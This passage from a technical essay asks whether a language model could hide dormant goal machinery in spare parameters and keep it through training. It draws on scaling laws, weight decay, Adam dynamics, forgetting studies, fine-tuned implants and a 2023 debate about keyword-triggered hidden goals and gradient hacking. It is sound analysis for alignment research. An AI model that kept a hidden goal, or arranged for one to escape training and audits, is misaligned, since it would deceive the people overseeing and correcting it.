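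If other kinds of circuit had the same limit, the 1,000 circuits in the worked example would be far too many. Circuits of width 100 would work better with their own neurons, and only 100 would fit. Goal machinery of that width would then have to use idle neurons or displace something else. But the limit comes from one kind of circuit and a method that its designers did not optimise for it, so it may be too strict.

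### Fifty models in one set of weights

An older experiment stored whole trained models on top of one another. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, gave each model a key, a random list of +1s and −1s as long as the layer's input. To use model k, the network multiplies each input by the matching number in key k and then applies the shared weights:

y = W(cₖ ⊙ x)

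Here x is the input, cₖ is the key, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists item by item. The weights W contain every model, each with its signs flipped by its own key. Applying a key undoes the flips for its model but leaves the other models with random signs, so their contributions mostly cancel.

The rest is noise from the weights of all the unused models, as in the later construction. Cheung and colleagues estimate that with K models and a layer of width M, the squared size of the noise is about (K − 1)/M of the squared signal, provided that the weights match their inputs well. For 50 models, that is 2.4% at a width of 2,048 but 38% at a width of 128.

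In the experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits in 50 versions of the task, one after another. Each version scrambled the pixels in a different fixed order. An ordinary network overwrites what it learned earlier, and its average accuracy on the last ten tasks was 61.8% at the end of training, compared with 97.6% for a network with keys.

Larger networks lost less accuracy as models were added. With 2,048 neurons in each hidden layer, accuracy on the first task hardly changed after training on 49 others. In another experiment, with slowly rotating pictures of clothing, storing 1,000 models gave lower accuracy than storing ten, though still higher than an ordinary network's. Part of the loss may have come from training, because each of the 1,000 models saw a hundredth as much data as each of the ten.

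These results look better than the rotation test's, but the problem was easier. The intrinsic-dimension experiments found that recognising digits requires few independent adjustments, while a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons has nearly six million weights. The researchers also ran only one model at a time and supplied the right key for each task. A dormant function inside a language model would have to detect when to run while other circuits were active.

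### Whether trained networks compute this way

The constructions show what weights could do, but training may not find such weights. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about a small test case. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rarely active features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that the trained network computed more functions than it had neurons.

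Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the set-up had mixed a small amount of the other features into each target output. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared, even if they started from a network trained with it. They did not fully explain how the original network had used the mixing.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on the clean task with different measures of error. With squared error, the network handled half of the 100 features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all of them, though its outputs were about a fifth too small. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features, much as in Hänni and colleagues' construction. In every pair of features tested, moving the first feature's pattern of activity onto the second feature's neurons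 switched the output to the second feature.

Training can find circuits that share neurons, but whether it does depends on the loss. None of these three experiments used log loss, which language models train on. They also had only one layer of neurons, whereas the propagation error starts in the second layer. In preliminary work, one of the researchers behind the rotation test imitated the later layers by adding noise to the inputs of a small network. Training then connected each circuit to only a few neurons, as the construction requires. It had not done this without the noise.

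Early evidence also suggests that real models are far from the theoretical limit. Another of these researchers has been separating the weights of GPT-2 Small into independent components, and has rarely found more components than there are neurons in a layer. He expects wider models to have more circuits per neuron, but doubts that any model today approaches one circuit per weight.

That would not explain how language models store so many facts. The researchers suggest that many facts share circuits. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris" both end in "Paris", so one set of neurons could produce that word for both. An extra function that shared parts with existing circuits would add fewer weights, and therefore less noise, than the formulas for independent circuits predict.

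## The price of an extra function in prediction loss

The formulas for shared circuits give errors inside a network, not changes in log loss. Scaling laws give a cruder estimate, but it is in nats and measures how much an extra function would increase log loss.

### A first estimate

In the Chinchilla law, the loss from limited size is A/N^α. Suppose that an extra function occupies a share s of the N parameters and leaves the rest for prediction. For small s, the size term becomes

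A/[(1 − s)N]^α ≈ (A/N^α)(1 + αs)

The loss therefore rises by about

ΔL ≈ αA·N^(−α)·s

The original fit, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), has A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. For a network with a trillion parameters, N^α is about 12,000, so the size term, A/N^α, is about 0.034 nats per token. Multiplying this by α and by s, the fraction of the parameters an extra function takes, gives an increase in loss of about 0.0115s nats per token. A function that took 0.1% of the parameters would raise the loss by about 0.00001 nats per token, and one that took a millionth would raise it by about 0.00000001.

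The table repeats the calculation for smaller networks. The last column uses a million parameters, the upper estimate given earlier for storing a concept like honesty from scratch. All losses are in nats per token.

| Parameters in the network | Loss from limited size | Added loss if the function takes 0.1% | Added loss if it takes one million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 |
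| 10 billion | 0.162 | 0.000055 | 0.0000055 |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 0.000025 | 0.00000025 |
| 1 trillion | 0.034 | 0.000011 | 0.000000011 |

Making the network ten times larger cuts the prediction loss added by giving a fixed share of its parameters to an extra function by a factor of 2.2, but it cuts the loss added by giving up a fixed number of parameters by a factor of 22. If goal machinery needs about the same number of parameters in any network, the loss it adds falls very quickly as networks grow.

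This is an estimate, not a bound. In principle, a network could keep the function in a separate block of weights and otherwise match a well-trained network with (1 − s)N parameters. The formula would then give an upper limit on the loss the function must add, but training may not find that arrangement. The loss would be higher than estimated if the function's weights passed noise to other circuits or altered predictions on training text, and lower if the function shared weights with circuits the predictor needs anyway.

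### How far to trust the fit

The largest models in the 2022 fit had about 16 billion parameters, so the estimate for a trillion parameters extrapolates by a factor of about 60. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* warns of significant uncertainty in extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. It had only two comparable training runs at large scale, Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and Gopher with 280 billion.

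Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the original paper had rounded its constants too much. They recovered 245 of the runs from the coloured points in a published figure, left out five outliers and fitted the formula again, which gave A = 482 and α = 0.348. Most of the correction affects E and the data term, so the loss added by an extra function hardly changes. For a function that uses 0.1% of a trillion parameters, it falls from 0.0000115 to 0.0000112 nats.

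Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.02 for α. If α changes by that much and the size term at a billion parameters stays fixed, the prediction loss added by an extra function at a trillion parameters changes by about 8%. This assumes that the formula has the right shape, which is more doubtful than the value of α.

The choice of training runs can matter far more. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to models trained on Wikipedia. The fitted A was 4.26 million for runs in which model size and data grew together, and 239 for runs in which they varied separately. A higher α can offset a higher A within the range of the data, but the predictions of two such fits would increasingly diverge outside it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that scaling laws hold even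 for carefully tuned models with a few million parameters, but it also advises caution in extrapolating them.

The formula also needs the right floor, E. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested a power law with no floor, whose prediction for a 12-billion-parameter model was 0.50 nats too low. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, adding a floor cut the average prediction error from 22% to 6% in one series of models and to 10% in another.

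A newer law corrects another weakness. In the Chinchilla formula, the value of an extra parameter does not depend on how much text the network has trained on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters by estimating how steeply the loss fell around each point. The value of one more parameter fell roughly as 1/N^1.3, close to the 1/N^1.34 that the Chinchilla fit implies. But it also rose with data, roughly as D^0.13. They therefore added an exponent k:

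L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. With any other value, the size and data terms interact.

The measured slope implies that each parameter is worth about 35% more when a model trains on ten times as much text. This agrees with the earlier finding that rounding weights does more harm to models that have trained for longer. A heavily trained network therefore has less room for an extra function than a lightly trained one of the same size, but only by tens of percent. The estimate would have to be off by far more than that for an extra function to noticeably raise the loss of a trillion-parameter model.

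### Per token and in total

No one could detect an increase this small by comparing the losses of two training runs. The law of Videau and colleagues had an average error of 0.3 to 0.4% for runs within its range and 0.7 to 2.3% for much larger ones. At a loss of 2 nats, an error of 0.4% is 0.008 nats, about 700 times the loss added by a function that takes up 0.1% of a trillion-parameter network. Changing only the random seed typically shifts a small language model's final loss by around a thousandth of a nat or more. Frontier training runs are too expensive to repeat often enough to measure how much their final losses vary.

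The added loss looks much larger when summed over all the training text. A function that takes one million of a trillion parameters raises the loss by 0.0000000115 nats per token, which adds up to 115,000 nats over 10 trillion tokens. That amount of text is not unusual for a network of this size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* recommended about 21 trillion tokens.

Bayes' rule compares two models by multiplying their prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the data. A difference of 115,000 nats makes this ratio e^115,000, a number with about 50,000 digits. An exact Bayesian comparison would therefore reject the model with the extra function unless the prior odds favoured it by a similar factor. Under a simplicity prior, that would require its description to be about 166,000 bits shorter.

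This assumes that the two models are otherwise the same. Separately trained models make different predictions on most tokens, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Suppose their losses typically differ by 0.1 nats per token, in a random direction. Over 10 trillion independent tokens, these differences would add up to about 0.1 × √10^13, or 316,000 nats, in favour of one model or the other. The Bayesian comparison would still be decisive, but it could easily favour the model with the extra function. The small average increase in loss from that function would matter only between models that were otherwise almost identical.

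Both figures describe the same increase in prediction loss, and which one matters depends on how training selects a network. Gradient descent adjusts a single network in small steps, so it never compares two finished models over all the text.

### Why pruning succeeds when more parameters always help

Scaling laws imply that every additional parameter lowers the loss, but that most parameters in a large network lower it very little. This is consistent with pruning experiments, which show that networks can do without many of their parameters.

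According to the full Chinchilla formula, a network with 20% fewer parameters than a trillion-parameter network, trained from scratch, would have a loss only 0.003 nats higher. With half as many parameters, the increase would be 0.009 nats, and with a tenth as many it would be 0.04. Adding parameters always lowers the loss in this formula, but going beyond a trillion can lower it by at most 0.034 nats.

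Pruning a trained network raises its loss more than the scaling law predicts. For a model with seven billion parameters, the formula gives an increase of 0.014 nats if the model is 20% smaller, but removing 20% of LLaMA-7B's heads and neurons added 0.19 nats on Wikipedia text. Part of the gap comes from the choice of test text. The formula gives a difference of 0.035 nats between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whereas the LLaMA models of those sizes differed by 0.09 nats on the same Wikipedia text. Scaling up the 0.014 in the same proportion gives about 0.037 nats, so pruning still raised the loss roughly five times as much as training a smaller network would have.

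This is because training a smaller network fits all its parameters to that size, whereas a pruned network keeps parameters that were trained to work with the parts now missing. Measured by log loss, pruning is therefore an inefficient way to reach a smaller size, even if multiple-choice scores make it look better.

The increase in prediction loss also depends on when the extra function forms, since surplus parameters may be useful mainly while a network is learning. A function that formed early would compete for those parameters during that period, while one that formed late could use parameters no longer needed for learning and so increase the loss by less than the scaling law predicts.

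### How many bits a parameter holds

Another way to value a parameter is by the information it could store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each biography used varied English sentences to give a person's randomly chosen name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Apart from the name, these facts have about 2^47.6 possible combinations, so specifying them takes about 47.6 bits per person. They used a model's loss on the words that carried the facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

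The GPT-2-style models had between one million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so one person's facts took up about 24 parameters. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. No model stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter.

With 1,000 presentations per fact, models without any feed-forward blocks stored just as much as models with them. Rounding each weight to 8 bits made almost no difference to storage, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models that used only 8.8% of their parameters on any one token, and these stored only 1.3 times less than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters. Parameters that are idle on most tokens can therefore still store a lot of information.

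Morris and colleagues found the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters that memorised random tokens. The biography models also had to learn English sentences and connect facts to names, which may be why they stored less per parameter.

Parameters added after pretraining seem to hold a similar amount. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), a low-rank update to Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 bits of random data per trainable parameter. It stored the most on the largest dataset tested, so its true capacity may be greater.

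### What happens when the store is full

In the experiments on random tokens, a network that ran out of storage kept working, but it retained information about a shrinking fraction of its data as the dataset grew.

With real text, a network can also replace memorised details with general patterns. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on web text and found that models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. When the dataset was about as large as that capacity, the models became worse at predicting text they had not seen. With still more text, they memorised less of each passage and their predictions of unseen text improved. This improvement may occur because a network without room for every passage has to use the same stored information for several of them, which favours patterns that also apply to other text.

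Allen-Zhu and Li measured how useless text competes with useful text by mixing biographies with "junk" so that only one training token in eight was useful. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. This factor fell to 3 with 300 appearances and to 1.3 with 1,000. Since repetition recovered most of the lost knowledge, the junk seems to have hindered learning more than it used up capacity. Adding a label to the start of every useful passage also helped, cutting the 20-fold loss to twofold.

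Fact storage provides a check on the scaling-law estimate. By the scaling law, one parameter in a trillion-parameter network reduces total prediction loss by only about 0.1 nats over 10 trillion tokens. A parameter that stores one bit of a fact reduces it by 0.69 nats each time the fact comes up. If the fact comes up 100 times in those tokens, the reduction is 69 nats, about 600 times as much. An extra function that displaced a million such parameters would raise the loss by about 0.000007 nats per token, instead of the 0.00000001 implied by the scaling law.

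An efficient network would lose its least useful information first, such as facts that come up far less often, so the higher figure is probably an overestimate for a function that can be stored anywhere in the network. It could be realistic for a function that formed in a heavily used part and could not easily move. Either way, the increase in loss is too small to see in a single run.

### Adding languages to one network

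Multilingual training is the best-measured case of fitting more functions into a network of fixed size. As a network learns more languages, its predictions in each tend to get worse, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) studied this in *ATLAS* as part of 774 training experiments, which covered models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages.

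For K languages with equal amounts of text, they fitted the loss in each language as

L = E + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens per language. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Adding languages increases the loss from limited model size because φ is positive, but each language also needs less text of its own because ψ is negative. This means each language benefits from text in the others.

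By this formula, serving four times as many languages without making any of them worse requires 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language.

These figures imply that the number of parameters needed grows as about K^0.24. Going from one language to two takes 18% more parameters, from 10 to 11 takes 2.3% more, and from 100 to 101 takes 0.24% more. If languages shared nothing, each would need its own parameters, and the same steps would take 100%, 10% and 1% more. The percentage increase from adding a language is therefore roughly a quarter of what it would be without sharing, or slightly less.

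Longpre and colleagues found that adding a second language without enlarging the model raises prediction loss on the first about as much as removing 15% of the model's parameters. The proportional increase in loss was smaller in larger models. Enlarging the model offset this increase more effectively than adding text did.

How much languages help one another depends on how similar they are. The researchers trained two-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of two languages and counted the tokens needed to match a single-language model. If the second language neither helped nor hindered, the bilingual model would need twice as many tokens, since only half of them are in the language being tested. On average, it needed 2.23 times as many when the languages shared a script and 2.39 times as many when they did not. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.

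Most language pairs therefore interfered with each other slightly, even when they shared a script. These ratios combine competition for capacity with any benefit from shared learning, while the fitted formula separates the two. Close relatives such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but it gained less from other languages than they gained from it. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language tested.

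Part of the curse may come from training rather than a hard limit on capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space for representing text has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep its quality. The paper still found a curse in practice, and its size depended on the data, computing power and evaluation method. The proof covers only representations, and as with features and circuits, computing with many languages could require far more parameters than representing them.

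If goal machinery overlapped with prediction as much as languages overlap with one another, it would need about a quarter as many parameters as a separate system. The overlap could be larger if the predictor already models planning, or smaller if planning for its own goal requires different computations. Unlike goal machinery, knowledge of a language lowers the loss on text in that language, so training favors giving it capacity.

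### What implanted behaviours cost

A closer comparison is with behaviours that researchers deliberately train into a network and that don't help with its ordinary task. In 2018, researchers found that image classifiers held such behaviours in neurons that were idle on normal inputs. The spare-room hypothesis predicts this, but as with lottery tickets, the finding may not carry over to language models.

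In language models, implanted behaviours can affect ordinary text too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had given 20 of them false beliefs, such as wrong facts about baking cakes, and had taught six to give harmful advice, six to keep a word secret and one to prefer cats.

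The researchers ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 samples of web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations between the two versions at a middle layer. These average differences contained clear traces of the implanted subject, even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent that could see the traces was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

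When the researchers removed the traces from the activations, the fine-tuned models became better at predicting unrelated text and worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. This effect is expected from a small update that responds slightly to almost every input. In these models, the implanted content was not confined to idle capacity.

The increase in prediction loss may come from the training method rather than the capacity the behaviour needs. The researchers suspect that the models overfitted to very uniform examples. During pretraining, goal machinery would form while the model learned to predict all kinds of text, and any effect on those predictions would raise the loss that training was reducing. The machinery might therefore leave a much weaker trace, or none.

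Implanting other behaviours has damaged models more obviously. In the insecure-code experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, the update with the fewest trainable parameters made the most answers incoherent, so the number of trainable parameters is a poor measure of how much damage implanting a behaviour does.

A model's benchmark score could stay the same after an implant even if its prediction loss rose slightly. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. A test of that size could detect the damage in the insecure-code models, but not a loss increase of a hundred-thousandth of a nat per token.

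## Whether training removes a function that does not help prediction

The loss that an extra function adds matters only if training responds to it. People often conflate three claims about such a function: that it would arise at all, that it would last once present, and that training would remove it before training ends. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### What the gradient does

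Suppose that goal machinery has its own neurons, which output zero on every training text. The weights leading out of these neurons multiply zero, so changing them has no effect on the training loss. Changing the weights leading into the neurons has no effect either, unless the change is large enough to switch a neuron on. The gradients for both sets of weights are zero, so gradient descent neither removes the machinery nor improves it.

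It is hard for an extra function to stay completely inactive over trillions of training tokens. Each time it activates when it shouldn't and makes a prediction worse, the error produces a gradient on the weights involved. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that this would quickly destroy a "gradient hacker", a part of a network that steers training to protect its own goal. Because gradient descent adjusts every parameter separately, it would disrupt the hacker's internal workings, inputs and outputs at once, and make the rest of the network less sensitive to it.

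The argument is convincing for a function that regularly makes predictions worse. It is weaker for one that only causes rare false alarms, because a slightly stricter detector could stop them and leave the rest of the function intact. The gradient would then be zero again. Conjecture also concedes that a gradient hacker in a very flat region of the loss could last for a whole training run.

### The arithmetic of weight decay

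Weight decay acts even where the gradient is zero. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, write out the rule for AdamW, a common training algorithm for language models. At each step it multiplies every weight by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting, and then adds the gradient's contribution. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, a weight with no gradient keeps this share of its size after 100,000 steps:

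(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

The weight halves about every 23,000 steps. Training runs usually lower the learning rate over time, which slows the decay. If the learning rate falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero over the 100,000 steps, the weight ends at about 22% of its original value.

As weights decay, a function's output shrinks faster than the weights do. If a signal passes through two layers whose weights have decayed to 5% of their original size, the output falls to 0.25% of its original size.

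If a weight also serves prediction, however, predictions get worse as decay shrinks it, and the gradient pushes it back up until gradient and decay balance. This protects only what prediction needs. In the earlier example of two weights that must sum to 1, suppose they start at 0.9 and 0.1. Both always have the same gradient, which keeps their sum near 1 but doesn't preserve the difference between them. After 100,000 steps, the difference has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.04, and the weights are about 0.52 and 0.48. A function that relied on the difference would be almost gone, even though prediction still uses both weights.

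If the machinery for pursuing a goal used a predictor's planning circuit exactly as prediction does, training would preserve that circuit. Any other parts the machinery needed, such as its own detector or its own link to the output, would still decay.

### How Adam rescales gradients

The gradient that prediction puts on an extra function may be tiny, but AdamW does not use gradients at their original size. Like Adam, the algorithm it modifies, it keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. It then moves the weight by

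γ × m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a very small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If a gradient has the same value g at every step, m is g and √v is the size of g. The ratio is then close to 1 and the weight moves by the full 0.0003 per step, whether g is 1 or a millionth. A small, steady push against an extra function can therefore remove it quickly.

Most gradients are noisy, because each step uses a different sample of text. Suppose the noise is 1,000 times as large as the steady part, so that each step moves the weight by about 0.0003 in a random direction and 0.0000003 in a steady one. Ignoring decay, over 100,000 steps the steady part moves the weight by 0.03, and the noise moves it by about 0.0003 × √100,000, or 0.095. The random movement is about three times as large, so the steady push against the function has little reliable effect on any single weight.

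A rare false alarm has an outsized effect on a weight that belongs only to the extra function, because that weight's other recent gradients are all zero. With common settings for language models, one isolated gradient moves the weight by about six learning rates in total, or 0.0018, however small the gradient is. Ten such alarms could cancel most of a weight of 0.02. This amplification fails if the gradient is smaller than ε, which is possible when a step averages over millions of tokens. It also fails if the weight is shared, because the ordinary gradients from prediction already make v large.

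Older versions of Adam add the decay to the gradient and then rescale the sum, so an unused weight of 0.02 would shrink by the full 0.0003 per step and reach zero in about 70 steps. AdamW applies the decay separately, so unused weights last far longer.

### Reuse, interference and drift

Training might also repurpose an extra function's parameters for prediction. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, observed something similar in small networks that learned addition modulo 31 (keeping only the remainder after division by 31). In networks trained with the Adam optimizer, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average. These networks then learned subtraction about twice as fast as networks that had spread addition over all their neurons, largely by using these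 spare neurons.

A new task produces a strong gradient for reusing neurons, but a large predictor late in training would gain very little from reusing them. By the scaling-law estimate, putting a million parameters to better use in a trillion-parameter network lowers the loss by about 0.00000001 nats per token. Gradient descent also responds only to the effect of small changes to the weights. If a neuron never activates on the training text, its gradient is zero, even if a completely different set of weights would make it useful.

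Interference is another reason why training would change dormant circuits, since their weights pass on noise while other circuits are active. Some of this interference evidently survives training. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discuss "interference weights". These connections between a model's components are irrelevant or even harmful to its behaviour, and are thought to result from packing many features into few dimensions.

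The remaining force is random drift. It occurs along directions in which a change to the weights helps prediction on some tokens and harms it on others, with no effect on average. Each sample of text then pushes the weights slightly one way or the other. There is no such drift along directions that leave every prediction the same, because they have no gradient and no noise. Drift does not harm prediction, but an extra function that depends on the drifting weights gradually loses the values it needs, and nothing restores them. Changes to the features that the function's detector reads could disable it in the same way.

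### Competition between circuits

Weight decay can also determine which of two circuits remains when both perform the same task. The best-known evidence comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then learns to solve the new ones almost perfectly.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that such a network contains a memorising circuit, which forms quickly, and a generalising circuit, which forms slowly. Both predict the training examples correctly, but the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident outputs with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore makes the network rely less on the memorising circuit and more on the generalising one.

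A simplified version of their model shows when weight decay removes the less efficient circuit. Let the memorising circuit supply a share a of the output and the generalising circuit a share b, with a + b = 1. Suppose the memorising circuit needs weights twice as large as the generalising circuit to supply the whole output. Weight decay penalises squared weights, so if output is proportional to weight size, the penalty is 4a² + b². This is lowest at a = 0.2, where the memorising circuit still supplies a fifth of the output. If the output passes through two layers, halving it only requires dividing each weight by √2. The penalty is then 4a + b, which is lowest at a = 0, so the memorising circuit disappears.

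A memorising circuit needs larger weights for each extra example, while a generalising circuit does not. Varma and colleagues predicted that memorising would be more efficient below some critical number of examples. They trained networks on all the sums modulo 113 until every answer was correct, then continued training on only some of the sums. When this smaller set was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to nearly zero, which they called ungrokking. As they had predicted, the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay.

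Ungrokking is good evidence that training can dismantle a working circuit. The generalising circuit still gave the right answer to every remaining example, but a more efficient circuit for the same task replaced it. Dormant goal machinery has no task on training text, so no other circuit competes with it in this way. The weights used only by this machinery would decay even without competition, while the parts it shared with prediction would remain unless a more efficient circuit replaced them.

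Weight decay only partly explains grokking. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking also happens without it, though more slowly, and suggested that gradient descent itself has some similar effect. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that some networks learned to generalise without weight decay while their weights grew. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that a 12,000-parameter network grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% with decay set to 0.1, and none with decay set to 1, which prevented the network from learning at all. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) notes that surveys now emphasise that several mechanisms can operate together.

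Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied transformers that learned to use examples in their input, then lost that ability with longer training as a strategy that relied more on stored knowledge replaced it. The two strategies shared parts, and the early one could emerge quickly only because the later one was already slowly developing. If circuits for pursuing a goal shared parts with circuits for prediction, a network could lose the goal-directed behaviour and still keep some of the parts that produced it.

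### How fast unused knowledge fades

Memorised text is the best-studied example of something a network learns that later stops being useful. Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions, some of them 144 times, into the training data of a model with 124 million parameters, then continued training on clean text. After about five times as much text as the Chinchilla law recommends for the full training of such a model, it was no more accurate on the inserted questions than on questions it had never seen.

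They repeated the experiment on OLMo-7B, an open model that was already partly trained. Four repetitions of each question raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87% of that gain. In further tests on the 124-million-parameter model, forgetting was faster than weight decay alone would predict, and it happened even without weight decay. New learning therefore seems to overwrite old learning, in addition to the effect of weight decay.

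Forgetting was complete only when training continued on new text. When Bordt and colleagues instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped partway. This probably explains why *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), which trained models on the same text many times, found that forgetting levelled off, with larger models retaining more. Frontier models mostly train on new text, so they are closer to the case in which forgetting continues.

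Newly learned facts fade over a similar period. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) added facts to the training of OLMo-1B. For facts added in the middle or late stages, its fitted curves imply that the gain from adding them would vanish after roughly 13 to 60 billion further tokens. The curves follow the logarithm of the token count, so much of the loss comes early, and each tenfold increase in further training removes about the same amount.

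Larger models take longer to forget. Bordt and colleagues found that OLMo-7B, which has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same share. At about four million tokens per step, OLMo-7B's 25,000 steps come to about 100 billion tokens. If the number of tokens kept growing in proportion to parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 15 trillion tokens to forget as much, which is most of a training run. This extrapolates a long way from two models, but it suggests that unused functions could last much longer in frontier models.

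Language models seem to retain some memorized passages without needing to see them again. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) calculated how simulated training updates would affect passages that Pythia models could recite at the end of training. For passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, updates from other text tended to undo the memory, so repetition had to keep restoring it. For passages that appeared five times or fewer, updates from other text lay nearly perpendicular to the memory and had almost no effect on it on average.

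However, the study included only rare passages that were still memorized in the finished model. Most text that appears once or twice in training is not. The finding therefore shows that some weight changes can escape overwriting, but not that a typical one does. Eichin and colleagues also found that overwriting and weight decay did less damage in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 6.9 billion parameters.

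A model that no longer shows a piece of knowledge may still contain traces of it. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that models stopped reproducing some memorised email addresses, then reproduced them again after further training on text that shared fragments with those addresses. Similarly, a function that has faded might return with less training than it first took to learn.

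### The dispute over spare neurons

Many of these considerations came up in a 2023 online discussion of the post *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, which argued that training had optimised every part of a language model for prediction. According to the post, a model could simulate characters with goals, called masks, but would have no separate goal underneath them that made it depart from prediction.

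One commenter replied that a model could have "a lot of goal directedness" with only a tiny prediction error. In his example, a model has a one-in-a-trillion chance per token of producing a keyword, after which it pursues its own goal and ignores prediction. Giving the keyword that probability adds about 10⁻¹² nats per token to the loss, or about 10 nats over 10 trillion tokens. He added that removing such rare behaviour would help only by freeing its neurons, and that a large network has many to spare.

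The author asked whether anyone would expect part of a network to be left blank, since gradient descent "reaches in and adjusts every weight". The commenter gave several reasons why something could stay:

- If the lottery ticket hypothesis is right, training mainly develops the parts of a network that start out nearly useful, and the others only have to get out of the way.
- Behaviour that rarely affects the output produces very small gradients, and training may end before it removes that behaviour.
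- The same neurons may serve both prediction and the hidden goal, so any small change that weakened the goal would also harm prediction.

The commenter imagined an extreme case of entangled functions, in which a network runs a program under homomorphic encryption, computing with data while it stays encrypted. Any small change would turn the whole computation into nonsense, so gradient descent could not remove one part at a time. He admitted that such a structure was unlikely to form and offered it only as proof that some computations are hard to change gradually.

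Sager and colleagues found that a trained network relied on the equivalent of only 332 of the 2,048 neurons in a layer, so training can leave most of a layer almost unused, at least on a simple task. In their 256-neuron networks, nearly all neurons had similar outgoing weights when the network first fitted its training examples, and many of those weights shrank before it learned to generalise. Training created the spare neurons by weakening what they did, so they are poor evidence that a dormant function would survive in them.

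Lottery-ticket results are weaker support than the commenter suggested, because they do not show that the remaining weights contain working functions. His points about small gradients and entangled functions are stronger. Adam can amplify a small gradient, but not reliably if it is noisy, and weight decay cannot remove parts that prediction also needs.

The post's author conceded that lottery tickets made it more plausible for side computations to persist, and that small adjustments might not be able to remove the encrypted program. He accepted that an underlying goal could last "if it were to come to exist", but not that one would come to exist. He argued that gradient descent adds only what improves prediction, and that anything else has to arise by chance.

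### How such a function could first appear

The commenter thought that a small accidental change might be enough to produce goal machinery, because a predictor already needs goal-directed computation to predict people who pursue goals. A single faulty switch could activate that computation in the wrong context. The author replied that this would be a simulated character appearing at the wrong time, and that training would not reinforce the mistake. If the character went on to choose outputs for their effects on the world, it would count as goal machinery under the definition used here, wherever its goal came from.

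Another participant argued that goal machinery would not be extra, because strong prediction requires an internal planner. On this view, training does not determine the planner's goal as long as its outputs are accurate. The author eventually agreed that the network might contain a planner separate from the characters it simulates. He still expected training to give such a planner the goal of predicting the next token, because any other goal would sometimes lead to worse predictions. Neither side had experimental evidence on what goal such a planner would have.

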